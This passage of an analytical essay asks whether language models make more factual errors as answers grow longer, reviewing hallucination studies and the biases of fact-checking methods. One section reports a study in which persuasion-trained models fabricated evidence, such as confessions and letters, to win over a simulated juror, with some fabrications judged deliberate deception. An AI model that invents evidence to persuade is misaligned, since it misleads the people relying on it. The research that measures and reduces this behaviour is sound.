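Studies of more recent models have found both rising and flat error rates. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) looked at answers by Llama-3.1-8B about subjects with no Wikipedia page. Facts exhaustion predicts that accuracy will fall early in these answers, since the model should know little about the subjects. The paper reports no systematic increase in errors towards the end, though there were too few answers with more than 12 claims for a reliable result at those lengths. Perhaps the model had no facts it knew reliably to begin with, as in the biographies of little-known people that Spataru and colleagues found to mix true and false claims.

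Accuracy can also fall over the course of an answer when the task doesn't require recalling facts. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks with a single correct answer. In one, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G). The rule never changes and the prompt contains all the information needed, yet across the six tasks the models were more accurate early in their answers than later.

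To find out why, Amit and colleagues edited the letters a model had already written, making correct ones wrong or wrong ones correct, and had it write the next letter again. Earlier mistakes made the next letter less likely to be correct, and the share of mistakes so far had about twice the effect of mistakes in the last ten letters. Longer answers were also less accurate even with the same share of earlier mistakes, but 95 percent of this decline had occurred by about the 67th letter.

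DNA sequences exaggerate the problem in one respect. The scoring compares each letter with the one in the same position in the correct answer, so a model that skips a letter will get most of the later ones wrong too. Facts in a biography have no fixed positions. Zhao and colleagues found little error propagation and no effect of earlier text in biographies, so the DNA results probably don't fully carry over. But the DNA results do show that falling accuracy is not enough to establish facts exhaustion.

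In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on coding and on harder factual questions about law, research papers and medical guidelines. For everything except coding, they counted a claim as wrong if the source it cited didn't exist or didn't support it. Even with web search, about 30 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this test. They also report that GPT-5 family models can reach error rates of around 1 percent without search on an older test of long answers about well-documented subjects. Error rates that low leave little room on such subjects for a decline like the one in GPT-4o's biographies.

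In the legal questions, Fan and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. More reasoning led to longer answers with more claims:

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% |

With extra reasoning, GPT-5.2 made more claims and a much smaller share of them were wrong, while Opus made more claims at about the same error rate. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per answer, so the real increases in the number of claims may have been larger. These results show that a model can make more claims without a higher error rate. They don't refute facts exhaustion, because extra reasoning may improve recall enough to cancel out the effect of making more claims.

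Error rates rose over the three turns of each conversation, except in coding, where the questions became narrower. In later turns, the models repeated 3 to 20 percent of their incorrect references from the first turn, so part of the rise came from old mistakes rather than a shortage of new facts. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, however, accuracy rose from one message to the next. Whether accuracy rises or falls seems to depend on what the model is asked for in later turns.

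Fan and colleagues also compared questions about little-known artworks and research papers with questions about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the little-known ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the guessing to traces of the little-known items in the training text, which are enough to make a guess worthwhile. When a model runs out of familiar facts, it reaches subjects it has only partly learned before those it has learned nothing about, and it may be least likely to stop while it is on the partly learned ones.

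Adjusting for length can hide a drop in accuracy in longer answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositality* (2026) asked for one-sentence, ordinary and detailed answers to 50 questions, with source texts supplied. The detailed answers scored lower for faithfulness to the sources, but after a statistical adjustment for length they scored highest (0.82, against 0.71 for the one-sentence answers). The paper attributes the original gap to short answers having fewer claims to check. But if faithfulness is the share of claims that the sources support, adding claims lowers it only if the sources support a smaller share of the added claims. The adjusted scores show only that the detailed answers were more faithful than expected for their length.

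### From biographies to persuasion

The biography experiment isolates the effect of length better than the persuasion experiments do. Zhao and colleagues changed only the requested length in the prompt and always asked for accuracy. Writing five times as much raised GPT-4o's error rate by 4 percentage points. In the UK persuasion experiments, the same version of GPT-4o made about four times as many claims under the information prompt, and its error rate rose by 6 points in one study and 9 in another. The methods for counting and checking claims differ, but a length effect as large as the one in the biography experiment could account for a good part of that increase.

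It could account for much less of the 16-point increase for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o or the 28-point increase for Grok-3.

Persuasion also has no clear equivalent of a biography's very safe first sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't count obvious and extremely well-known facts, which would exclude many of the claims that make the start of a biography so accurate. The decline they measured must therefore come mostly from differences among less familiar facts, where accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies was almost flat.

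An argument, however, may run out of material faster than a biography, because it needs new facts that support one side, while a biography can use any true fact about the person. Much of a biography is also places, jobs and dates rather than statistics and named studies. The 400-word texts about early life may be the closest match to an argument, because they also required a lot of detail from a small supply of facts. Even there, the estimated error rate was only about 4 to 6 points higher in the second half than in the first.

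Researchers could adapt the topic test to persuasion. Given the same prompt, a model would make twenty claims for one policy in some conversations and ten claims for each of two policies in others. If the model were running out of facts, the two-policy conversations would be more accurate, and the first ten claims for a single policy would be as accurate as those in a ten-claim argument. If the prompt had made the model less careful from the start, both kinds of conversation would have about the same error rate.

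## Training that rewards persuasion or detail

Researchers can change what training rewards while the available facts stay the same. This can help show whether a model makes false claims because it is short of facts or because it has become more willing to make things up. In the UK experiments, reward modelling only selected among drafts a model had already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

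### Persuading a juror from a fixed list of evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to make two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, more persuasive. The models played the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In each case, the prosecutor received a numbered list of evidence and had three rounds to convince a juror played by a larger Qwen model. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest and to write about 500 words per round. The reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

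Because the model may use only the facts on a fixed list, any other specific fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, counts as a fabrication. A second model counted the fabrications, leaving out inferences from real evidence. A separate check tested for distortions of that evidence.

The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100 others. In some games, they used a "stubborn" juror that started with a probability of guilt of only 10 percent. Before training, the 4B model raised that probability by 49 percentage points and the 8B model by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. Fabrications rose from about 1 per game to more than 6. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

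Wei and colleagues published the number of fabrications but not the total number of claims. Suppose a model made 20 claims per game before training, one of them fabricated. With six fabrications after training, its error rate would stay at 5 percent only if it made 120 claims. That would be one claim for every 12 or 13 words at the requested length, so the error rate very probably rose, though we can't calculate by how much.

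### Did the evidence run out first?

The published transcripts contain one case that looks like running out of facts and one that mostly doesn't.

In a forgery case, the trained 8B model used all seven listed pieces of evidence in its first message. By the third round, when the juror was already 92 percent sure of guilt, it was presenting a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, none of which existed. The model made these up after it had used all the real evidence, as facts exhaustion predicts.

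In a theft case, the trained 4B model used five of the seven pieces of evidence in its first message. The juror replied that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second round, the model invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although no trial in the collection is later than 1913. It still had two real pieces of evidence left, but both were arguably weak for a prosecutor: one defendant had been drunk and the other sober, and a witness said she had put the missing bag on her own bed, which if anything helped the defence.

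A model with little new evidence left can still argue from what it has already presented. Another version of the 4B model, which the researchers had penalised for fabricating, argued the same theft case. It used six of the seven pieces of evidence in its first message and spent the second explaining how they fitted together. The juror's estimate rose from 35 to 82 percent, enough to convict.

Two cases are too few to show how often each pattern occurs. But the test cases and their evidence were the same before and after training, so a shortage of evidence can't explain why fabrications rose from about one per game to six. Training must have changed how the models dealt with any shortage, which fits the models becoming less cautious better than it fits their running out of facts alone.

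The simulated juror probably rewarded fabrication more than real people would, because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for case, model and prompt type, and found that fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, also did well. In the UK experiments, inaccurate claims had no such persuasive advantage.

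### Did the models recognise their own fabrications?

Lowered caution implies that a model has some doubt about a claim but makes it anyway. To test whether the models could recognise their fabrications, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims each from the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model from each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

The researchers asked the model in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the background, the evidence and the claim. In the second, the researchers replayed the trial up to the message containing the fabrication, and the judge then interrupted with a question the model had to answer truthfully.

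Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, probably because they were more blatant. But given the same claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes when they were still playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination, meaning the model doesn't recognise them as false. The test can't show which happened when the model wrote a particular claim, since a model may spot a fabrication when asked but never check for one while writing.

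The researchers then trained models to recognise fabrications while still rewarding them for persuasion. The models became almost perfect at the recognition test, but they used about as many types of forbidden tactic per game as before. Failing to recognise fabrications was therefore probably not the main problem. (The forbidden tactics also include distorting evidence and pressuring the juror, so this measure could miss a fall in the number of fabrications.)

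### Instructions, examples and penalties

Listing the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics in the prompt helped only a little. Before any persuasion training, it reduced the number of forbidden types of tactic used per game by 6 percent for the 4B model and 14 percent for the 8B model. Fine-tuning on examples of honest games reduced it further, by as much as 45 percent for the 4B model. But most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers began rewarding persuasion.

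In one game, the 4B model listed the tactics it would avoid, including "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then presented an invented letter dated 1 November 1849 and placed that date a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

Changing the reward to penalize forbidden tactics worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of forbidden tactic used in a game, while raising the juror's belief from 10 to 100 percent earned 0.9. After 200 training steps, the number of types had fallen by 57 percent for the 4B model and 55 percent for the 8B model. It fell by 72 and 60.5 percent, respectively, when the models had also learned from honest games played by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

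The penalised models gained less in persuasiveness. Their effect on the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, or by 31 and 48.5 percent with the GPT-5.4-mini examples. Without a penalty, it grew by about three quarters for the 4B model and more than doubled for the 8B model.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in tactics that pressured the juror, such as telling the juror what probability to assign. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty for a tactic did not depend on how often it appeared. A game with six fabrications lost the same 0.3 as a game with one, so the penalty did not discourage further fabrication after the first. Penalizing each fabricated claim would test this explanation.

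### Newer models that cite more

Unlike the Old Bailey experiment, *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports both a count of fabrications and a total. The paper mainly presents a collection of 14,056 research-level mathematics problems. In a side experiment, eight models without internet access worked on 90 of the problems. The models formed four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. An AI agent with web search then checked whether the papers, books and websites mentioned in the models' reasoning existed.

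The last column below shows how many fake references the newer model would have produced at the older model's rate.

| Older and newer model | References per problem | Fake references per problem | Fake share | Fakes expected at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% | 7.9 |
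| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% | 7.2 |

The newer model produced more fake references in every pair, but for different reasons. For the smaller Qwen models, the constant-rate account fits almost exactly, since the newer model made over five times as many references at the same error rate. The larger Qwen model became more accurate, and its number of fakes still rose slightly because it cited more. For DeepSeek and Kimi, the number of references and the error rate both rose. (The older Kimi model's 5.3 percent rests on only about nine fake references in total.)

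When all four pairs are combined, the fake share falls slightly, from about 19 percent for the older models to 17 percent for the newer ones, even though it rose sharply in two pairs. The combined share fell because Qwen3 235B, which had the highest fake share, supplied about 60 percent of the older models' references.

A fake here is a source that doesn't exist. The agent did not check whether the real sources supported the models' claims, so the share of misleading references could be higher than the share of fakes. The references also come from the models' reasoning, some of which a user may never see.

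Son and colleagues conjecture that newer models cite more because they were trained with search tools, which rewards a model for looking things up and basing its claims on the sources it finds. A model that learns to cite out of habit may keep doing so when it has no search tool, and invent the references it would normally have retrieved. The researchers present this only as a hypothesis because the newer models also differ in size, data and other training. A direct test would compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained with search.

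If the conjecture is right, this training causes a claim-type shift even when the prompt doesn't ask for evidence. But the prompt still matters. Son and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on 500 of the problems, with and without an instruction to make a real attempt and point out unresolved steps. The instruction cut the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 38 to 7 percent.

### Rewarding accuracy and detail together

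*FLAME* (2024) argued that ordinary post-training can also encourage hallucination, because training models to be helpful pushes them towards long, detailed answers. To reduce this, it fine-tuned the model on its own answers to factual questions, instead of text containing facts the model might not know, and then rewarded accuracy.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, lowered the accuracy score for biographies from 53.9 to 51.6. The drop in the original experiment was similar, from 44.7 to 42.3.

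A reward for accuracy alone has the opposite problem, since a model can score well by stating one safe fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to reason at length before answering. Its reward for each answer was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

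Here $T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number that web search results support, and $J$ is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The accuracy term also slightly favours longer answers. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 40 out of 50 scores 40/51, or 0.78.

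The researchers trained versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of factual questions. Each error rate below is the average number of unsupported claims divided by the average total number of claims. The published figures instead average each answer's share of accurate claims, which gives somewhat higher error rates (55 percent for the original model, for example).

| What the reward included | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Total | Error rate | Answers preferred to the original model's |
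|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no added training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | 48% | – |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 25% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 22% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 27% | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 28% | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 28% | 45.7% |

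Chen and colleagues chose the version with accuracy and relevance as their main model. It made 23 percent more supported claims than the original but fewer claims overall, so its lower error rate doesn't show that a model can make more claims without more mistakes.

When training also rewarded detail, but with a low weight, the model made exactly as many claims as the original and 42 percent fewer unsupported ones. With a high weight, it made 15.6 more claims than the original and 5.1 fewer errors. As with fine-tuning in the UK experiments, training must have improved the original claims as well as adding new ones.

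A model can therefore give more facts without making more errors. One that becomes less accurate when a prompt asks for more facts hasn't necessarily run out of true ones. Llama's weights contained many true facts that the original model wasn't using, and the added reasoning may have helped it recall them. But reasoning alone isn't enough to keep a model accurate. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, made more supported claims than the similar Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 against 21.9), but its accuracy was 13 points lower. Chen and colleagues, who compared the two, suspect that training for mathematics and coding neglects factual accuracy.

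### More detail at a steady error rate

Comparing the trained versions with each other isolates the effect of the reward for detail. Raising its weight from zero to high, while also rewarding accuracy and relevance, added 21.4 claims and 6.2 errors. The error rate was therefore 29 percent for the additional claims, compared with 27 percent for the claims in the shorter answers. These rates are nearly equal, as the constant-rate account predicts.

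But the more detailed answers were also less relevant, and the judge's preference for them fell from 54.4 to 45.7 percent. When the reward ignored relevance, adding a reward for detail brought 8.7 more claims and only 0.4 more errors, or about 5 extra errors per 100 extra claims. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

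So a model can avoid running out of true claims by changing the subject. In the biography experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o was also more accurate when it could divide its answer between two topics. A steady error rate in longer answers therefore doesn't show that the model has plenty of facts about the original question. To test that, researchers would need to count only the relevant claims.

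Amatya and colleagues measured accuracy for several training methods after leaving out claims that were supported but irrelevant. This lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more general questions. Such claims appeared in 36 percent of the biographies written by their version of Chen's model, and about as often with other methods that produced long answers.

### How well the gains hold up

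Chen and colleagues used automatic fact-checking for both the reward and the final test, with no human check. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write claims that the checker accepts.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the improvement and mostly failed. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for biographies and 2.8 for general questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. But they used 11 percent of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so their result is weak evidence against the full method. They also trained the same Llama model with four other methods, and none gave a substantial improvement.

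They did confirm one smaller gain by testing a model released by the developers of another method, FactAlign. Here too, the error rate fell with almost no change in the number of claims. The original model made 46.0 claims per answer, of which 14.7 were unsupported, while the FactAlign version made 45.2, of which 12.0 were unsupported. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar accuracy reward to four models and measured a score that combines accuracy with the number of supported claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 61.5 to 68.0. It rose by less than 2 points for Qwen3-14B and fell slightly for the two smaller Qwen models.

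Researchers have also tried rewards that are harder to satisfy with filler. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a list of facts prepared in advance and penalises excessive length.

Luo and colleagues instead let models consider doubtful facts while reasoning but taught them to leave out or soften those facts in the answer. They fact-checked each step of the model's reasoning, labelled it reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in the answer that came from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, these edits raised accuracy from 68 to 80 percent. They then trained four models to produce both the labels and the edited answers, and the combined score rose for all four, by between 3 and 10 points.

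Training models to decline questions they were likely to get wrong worked much less well, lowering the combined score by 23 to 37 points. When a model refuses to answer because it is unsure of many of its claims, it also withholds the true ones.

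## How fact-checking methods affect the measured error rate

Most of the error rates so far come from automatic checkers, which can reject true claims and accept false ones. If a checker rejects a larger share of true claims when a model produces more of them, measured accuracy will fall even if the model is as reliable as before.

### How the UK experiments checked claims

In the 2025 UK experiments, GPT-4o extracted the claims from each AI message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored them from 0 to 100. Scores above 50 counted as accurate. The checker received the claims one at a time, without the conversation, and had to give a short explanation and its sources. The instructions included no option for claims it couldn't judge.

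Hackenburg and colleagues compared this pipeline with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. GPT-4o's claim counts correlated at 0.87 with the professionals' average, and the accuracy scores at 0.84. These correlations were higher than those between the two professionals (0.78 for counts and 0.67 for accuracy), partly because averaging two people's ratings removes some of the noise.

These results are good, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate model in Study 3. None came from Grok-3 or the March 2025 GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell the most under the information prompt. The messages also contained at most about ten claims each, but this is less of a problem because even Grok-3 averaged only five or six per message under that prompt.

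A correlation also doesn't show whether a checker has a constant bias, because lowering all its scores by 15 points wouldn't change their correlation with the professionals' scores. And the researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample, where most claims are true.

The claim counts have some independent support. In Study 3, the information prompt raised participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" by 7 to 11 points for each of the four models. There is no similar check on accuracy.

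### True claims that a search can't confirm

Suppose a model arguing for a new bypass makes ten claims that many newspapers have reported, then ten more from a council's little-read traffic reports, and all twenty are true. If the checker confirms all of the first ten but only seven of the second ten, measured accuracy falls from 100 percent after ten claims to 85 percent after twenty.

Measured accuracy would follow the same pattern if the model were running out of facts, recovering when it changed the subject and falling sooner on obscure topics. Facts that appear in few documents are hard for a model to recall and hard for a search to find, so it is difficult to tell whether the model has run out of facts or the search has missed evidence for true claims.

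In the UK experiments, a score of exactly 50 counted as inaccurate, so if the checker gave 50 to every claim it couldn't confirm, obscure true claims would have raised the error rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average scores fell too far. For the March GPT-4o, the accurate share fell by 16 percentage points under the information prompt. If the only change had been true claims dropping to a score of 50, the average score would have fallen by at most 8 points, because each of those claims would have lost at most 50. It fell by 15 points, from 73 to 59. Grok-3's average fell by 23 points, when this explanation allows at most 14. In the other four comparisons between prompts, the average also fell by more than this explanation allows.

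However, the checker may have given much lower scores to claims it couldn't confirm, and the averages can't rule this out. For example, it might score a real but obscure survey at 10 because it found no trace of the survey.

### Checkers for long answers

Research on long answers has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers on 786 facts from 18 biographies. Three university students judged each fact with full internet access, and the researchers took the majority view as correct.

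| Method | Where it looks | Agreement with the human judges | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | The person's Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | Under 1 minute |
| SAFE | Google, with five searches per fact | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | The person's Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against a single page, which leaves out many true facts. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's page confirms it.

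More searching doesn't always make fact-checking more accurate. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rejected the true statement that *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, because its searches kept returning a snippet that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards. BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues developed and used for their length experiments, correctly accepted the statement after a single search.

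BAFE agreed with the judges on 89 percent of facts, so it disagreed on about one in nine. That is higher than the measured error rate in GPT-4o's biographies, which was 5.5 percent for the shortest and 9.5 percent for the longest. Lower agreement on longer biographies could distort the trend, but Zhao and colleagues don't report agreement by length. The judges also had to mark a statement as unsupported if they couldn't infer it from reliable sources, so a true fact that nobody could find online would count as an error for both the judges and the checker.

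Checking claims only against Wikipedia can count true ones as errors, but how often this happens is uncertain. *FActScore* describes a small test of 30 facts ChatGPT gave about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support. A wider web search confirmed three of them, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the least known. Counting a tenth of the rejected facts as true would raise the lower figure only to about 24 percent, so most of the drop was real.

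Wrongly rejecting true claims distorts the measured error rate more when a model is accurate. Suppose a checker rejects 3 percent of true claims and catches every false one. If 40 percent of a model's claims are false, about 4 percent of the rejections are wrong, but that share rises to 36 percent if only 5 percent of the claims are false. GPT-4o's biographies are closer to the second case, so their error rates are easier to distort than Grok-3's.

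### Checkers that accept too much

Missing evidence can also make a checker accept too many claims. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90 percent of the facts, while human annotators using Wikipedia found only 58 percent supported. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT accepted 65 percent, and most of its remaining mistakes were still accepting unsupported facts.

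This bias would hide a rise in errors. A model short of real evidence is more likely to invent some, such as a survey with a plausible result, and a checker may accept it because nothing online contradicts it. The UK checker could use its own knowledge as well as web sources, so it may have accepted some claims this way. It may also have accepted more false claims from other versions of GPT-4o, if they had learned the same false facts.

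### One mistake counted several times

Splitting a sentence into small claims can make one mistake count as several. Suppose a model makes up "a 2023 Leeds study of 4,000 patients that found an 18 percent fall in waiting times". Checking the sentence as a whole gives one error, but splitting it may give four, for the study's date, place, size and result. If a model names more studies as its answers get longer, splitting will make the measured error rate rise faster.

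The *FActScore* annotators labelled such dependent facts "irrelevant". For example, one biography of the singer Ylona Garcia falsely listed a television programme among her appearances. The annotators marked her appearance as unsupported and the claim that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant. *FActScore* still includes irrelevant facts in the total, so they lower the score just as errors do. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score from 58 to about 65 percent.

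Splitting claims can also lower the error rate, because it produces easy claims such as "she is a singer". The UK pipeline kept claims whole and left out obvious ones, so neither effect should have been large there.

### Conversations with no claims

The published UK accuracy figures leave out conversations that contained no claims. Leaving them out can distort the comparison between prompts.

Suppose a model talks to ten people, seven about hospital waiting lists and three about an obscure planning rule. Under the basic prompt, it makes factual claims only about waiting lists, and 90 percent are accurate. Under the information prompt, it makes claims in all ten conversations, and 90 percent of those about waiting lists and 60 percent of those about the planning rule are accurate. Average accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent, even though the model hasn't become less accurate on either topic.

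The sample sizes in Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement can be used to estimate how many conversations this affected in Study 3. Some kinds of conversation normally contain no claims. The last column below shows how accurate the model would have to be in those conversations for this effect alone to explain its fall in accuracy.

| Model | Conversations without claims under the other prompts | Accuracy needed to explain the whole fall |
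|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 42% | 77% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 25% | 43% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | about 17% | Impossible (below zero) |
| Grok-3 | about 13% | Impossible (below zero) |

For the August GPT-4o, 77 percent is plausible because it was 90 percent accurate in the conversations where it did make claims, so its 5-point fall may come largely from making claims on harder topics. The falls for the March version and Grok-3 are too large to explain this way.

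Averaging the error rate by conversation gives a conversation with 3 claims as much weight as one with 30. If conversations with more claims are less accurate, this understates the overall error rate under every prompt. The measured rise in the error rate between prompts could be too large or too small, depending on which prompt's conversations vary more in number of claims.

### Facts that have gone out of date

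The UK conversations took place between December 2024 and May 2025. GPT-4o extracted claims under instructions not to mention that its training data ended in October 2023. Britain changed government in July 2024, so a model with that training data could describe the previous government's plans as current policy.

A checker with web search should reject an outdated claim, and the reader has received false information. But the model made this error by accurately recalling a fact that is no longer true, not by running out of facts. Requests for figures and recent research probably produce more of these errors, which would make the error rate rise with the number of claims.

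The opposite problem affects models with newer training data than the checker's. If such a model correctly mentions a recent event and the search finds nothing, the checker may rely on its older training data and reject the claim. This would make newer models look less accurate than they are.

### How well models check political claims

Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). They scored the models using macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

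Without outside information, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning before answering added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful sources. When given summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best model scored 0.90.

Rating claims on PolitiFact's scale was a harder task than the UK checker's. A model that confuses "True" with "Mostly True" loses points on that scale but would still put the claim on the correct side of 50. The low scores therefore don't contradict the 0.84 correlation with professionals, or the similar result that Lin and colleagues got with news articles.

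But the results show that a checker depends heavily on finding the right evidence. The summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the 0.90 mostly shows that models can use a fact-check someone has already written. OpenAI's search models often cited PolitiFact too. A persuasive chatbot's claim about a British planning rule is unlikely to have a published fact-check, so the UK checker's task was harder in that respect.

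Stanford also reports that the models' sources were mostly credible but leaned left. This lean could lower the scores of right-leaning arguments, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between prompts in the UK experiments, because prompts were assigned to issues at random.

### What random assignment protects against

A checker can be biased and still detect a real difference between two prompts. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $f$ the share of true claims the checker rejects, and $m$ the share of false claims it accepts. The measured error rate is

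$$f(1-e) + (1-m)e = f + (1-f-m)\,e$$

If $f$ and $m$ are the same under both prompts, the measured difference is

$$(1-f-m)(e_2-e_1)$$

If a checker does better than chance, a constant bias makes a real rise in the error rate look smaller but can't create one, because the true error rate is multiplied by $1 - f - m$, which is between 0 and 1. For example, if the checker marks 10 percent of true claims as false ($f$) and 20 percent of false claims as true ($m$), a true rise from 10 to 30 percent would appear as a rise from 17 to 31 percent.

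The weakest assumption is that the bias is constant across prompts. Random assignment makes the participants and issues similar under each prompt, but the claims can still differ. The information prompt asked for named studies and unfamiliar facts, which are harder to confirm, so $f$ could have risen. If invented studies were also harder to disprove, $m$ could have risen too, which would hide some of the errors.

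The bias can also vary with the model that wrote the text. One automatic checker in *FActScore* rated ChatGPT's biographies 58.7 percent accurate, close to the human figure of 58.3 percent. It rated biographies from Perplexity's search-based system 61.6 percent accurate, well below the human figure of 71.5 percent.

The August GPT-4o helps to limit how much a change in $f$ could explain. Under the information prompt in Study 3, the checker rejected only about 16 percent of its claims. Even if every one of those claims was true, the checker rejected about 16 percent of true claims from this model. Suppose it did the same for the other models under that prompt:

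| Model in Study 3 | Measured error rate, other prompts | Measured error rate, information prompt | Lowest true error rate, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| Grok-3 | 27% | 55% | 47% |

GPT-4.5's rise could disappear. The March GPT-4o would still have a small rise and Grok-3 a large one, even if the checker had wrongly rejected nothing under the other prompts. To account for Grok-3's rise, the checker would have to reject a far larger share of Grok-3's true claims than of the August GPT-4o's. That could happen if Grok-3's facts were much more obscure or more recent, but the gap is very large.

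Fact-checking mistakes could more easily explain the rise in measured errors in GPT-4o's biographies. If the true error rate were 3 percent at every length, BAFE would produce the measured rise by wrongly rejecting just 2.6 percent of true facts in the shortest biographies and 6.7 percent in the longest. The difference between writing about one topic and two was even smaller, at 2 to 3 points. Having people recheck the rejected facts from short and long biographies would show how much of the rise is real.
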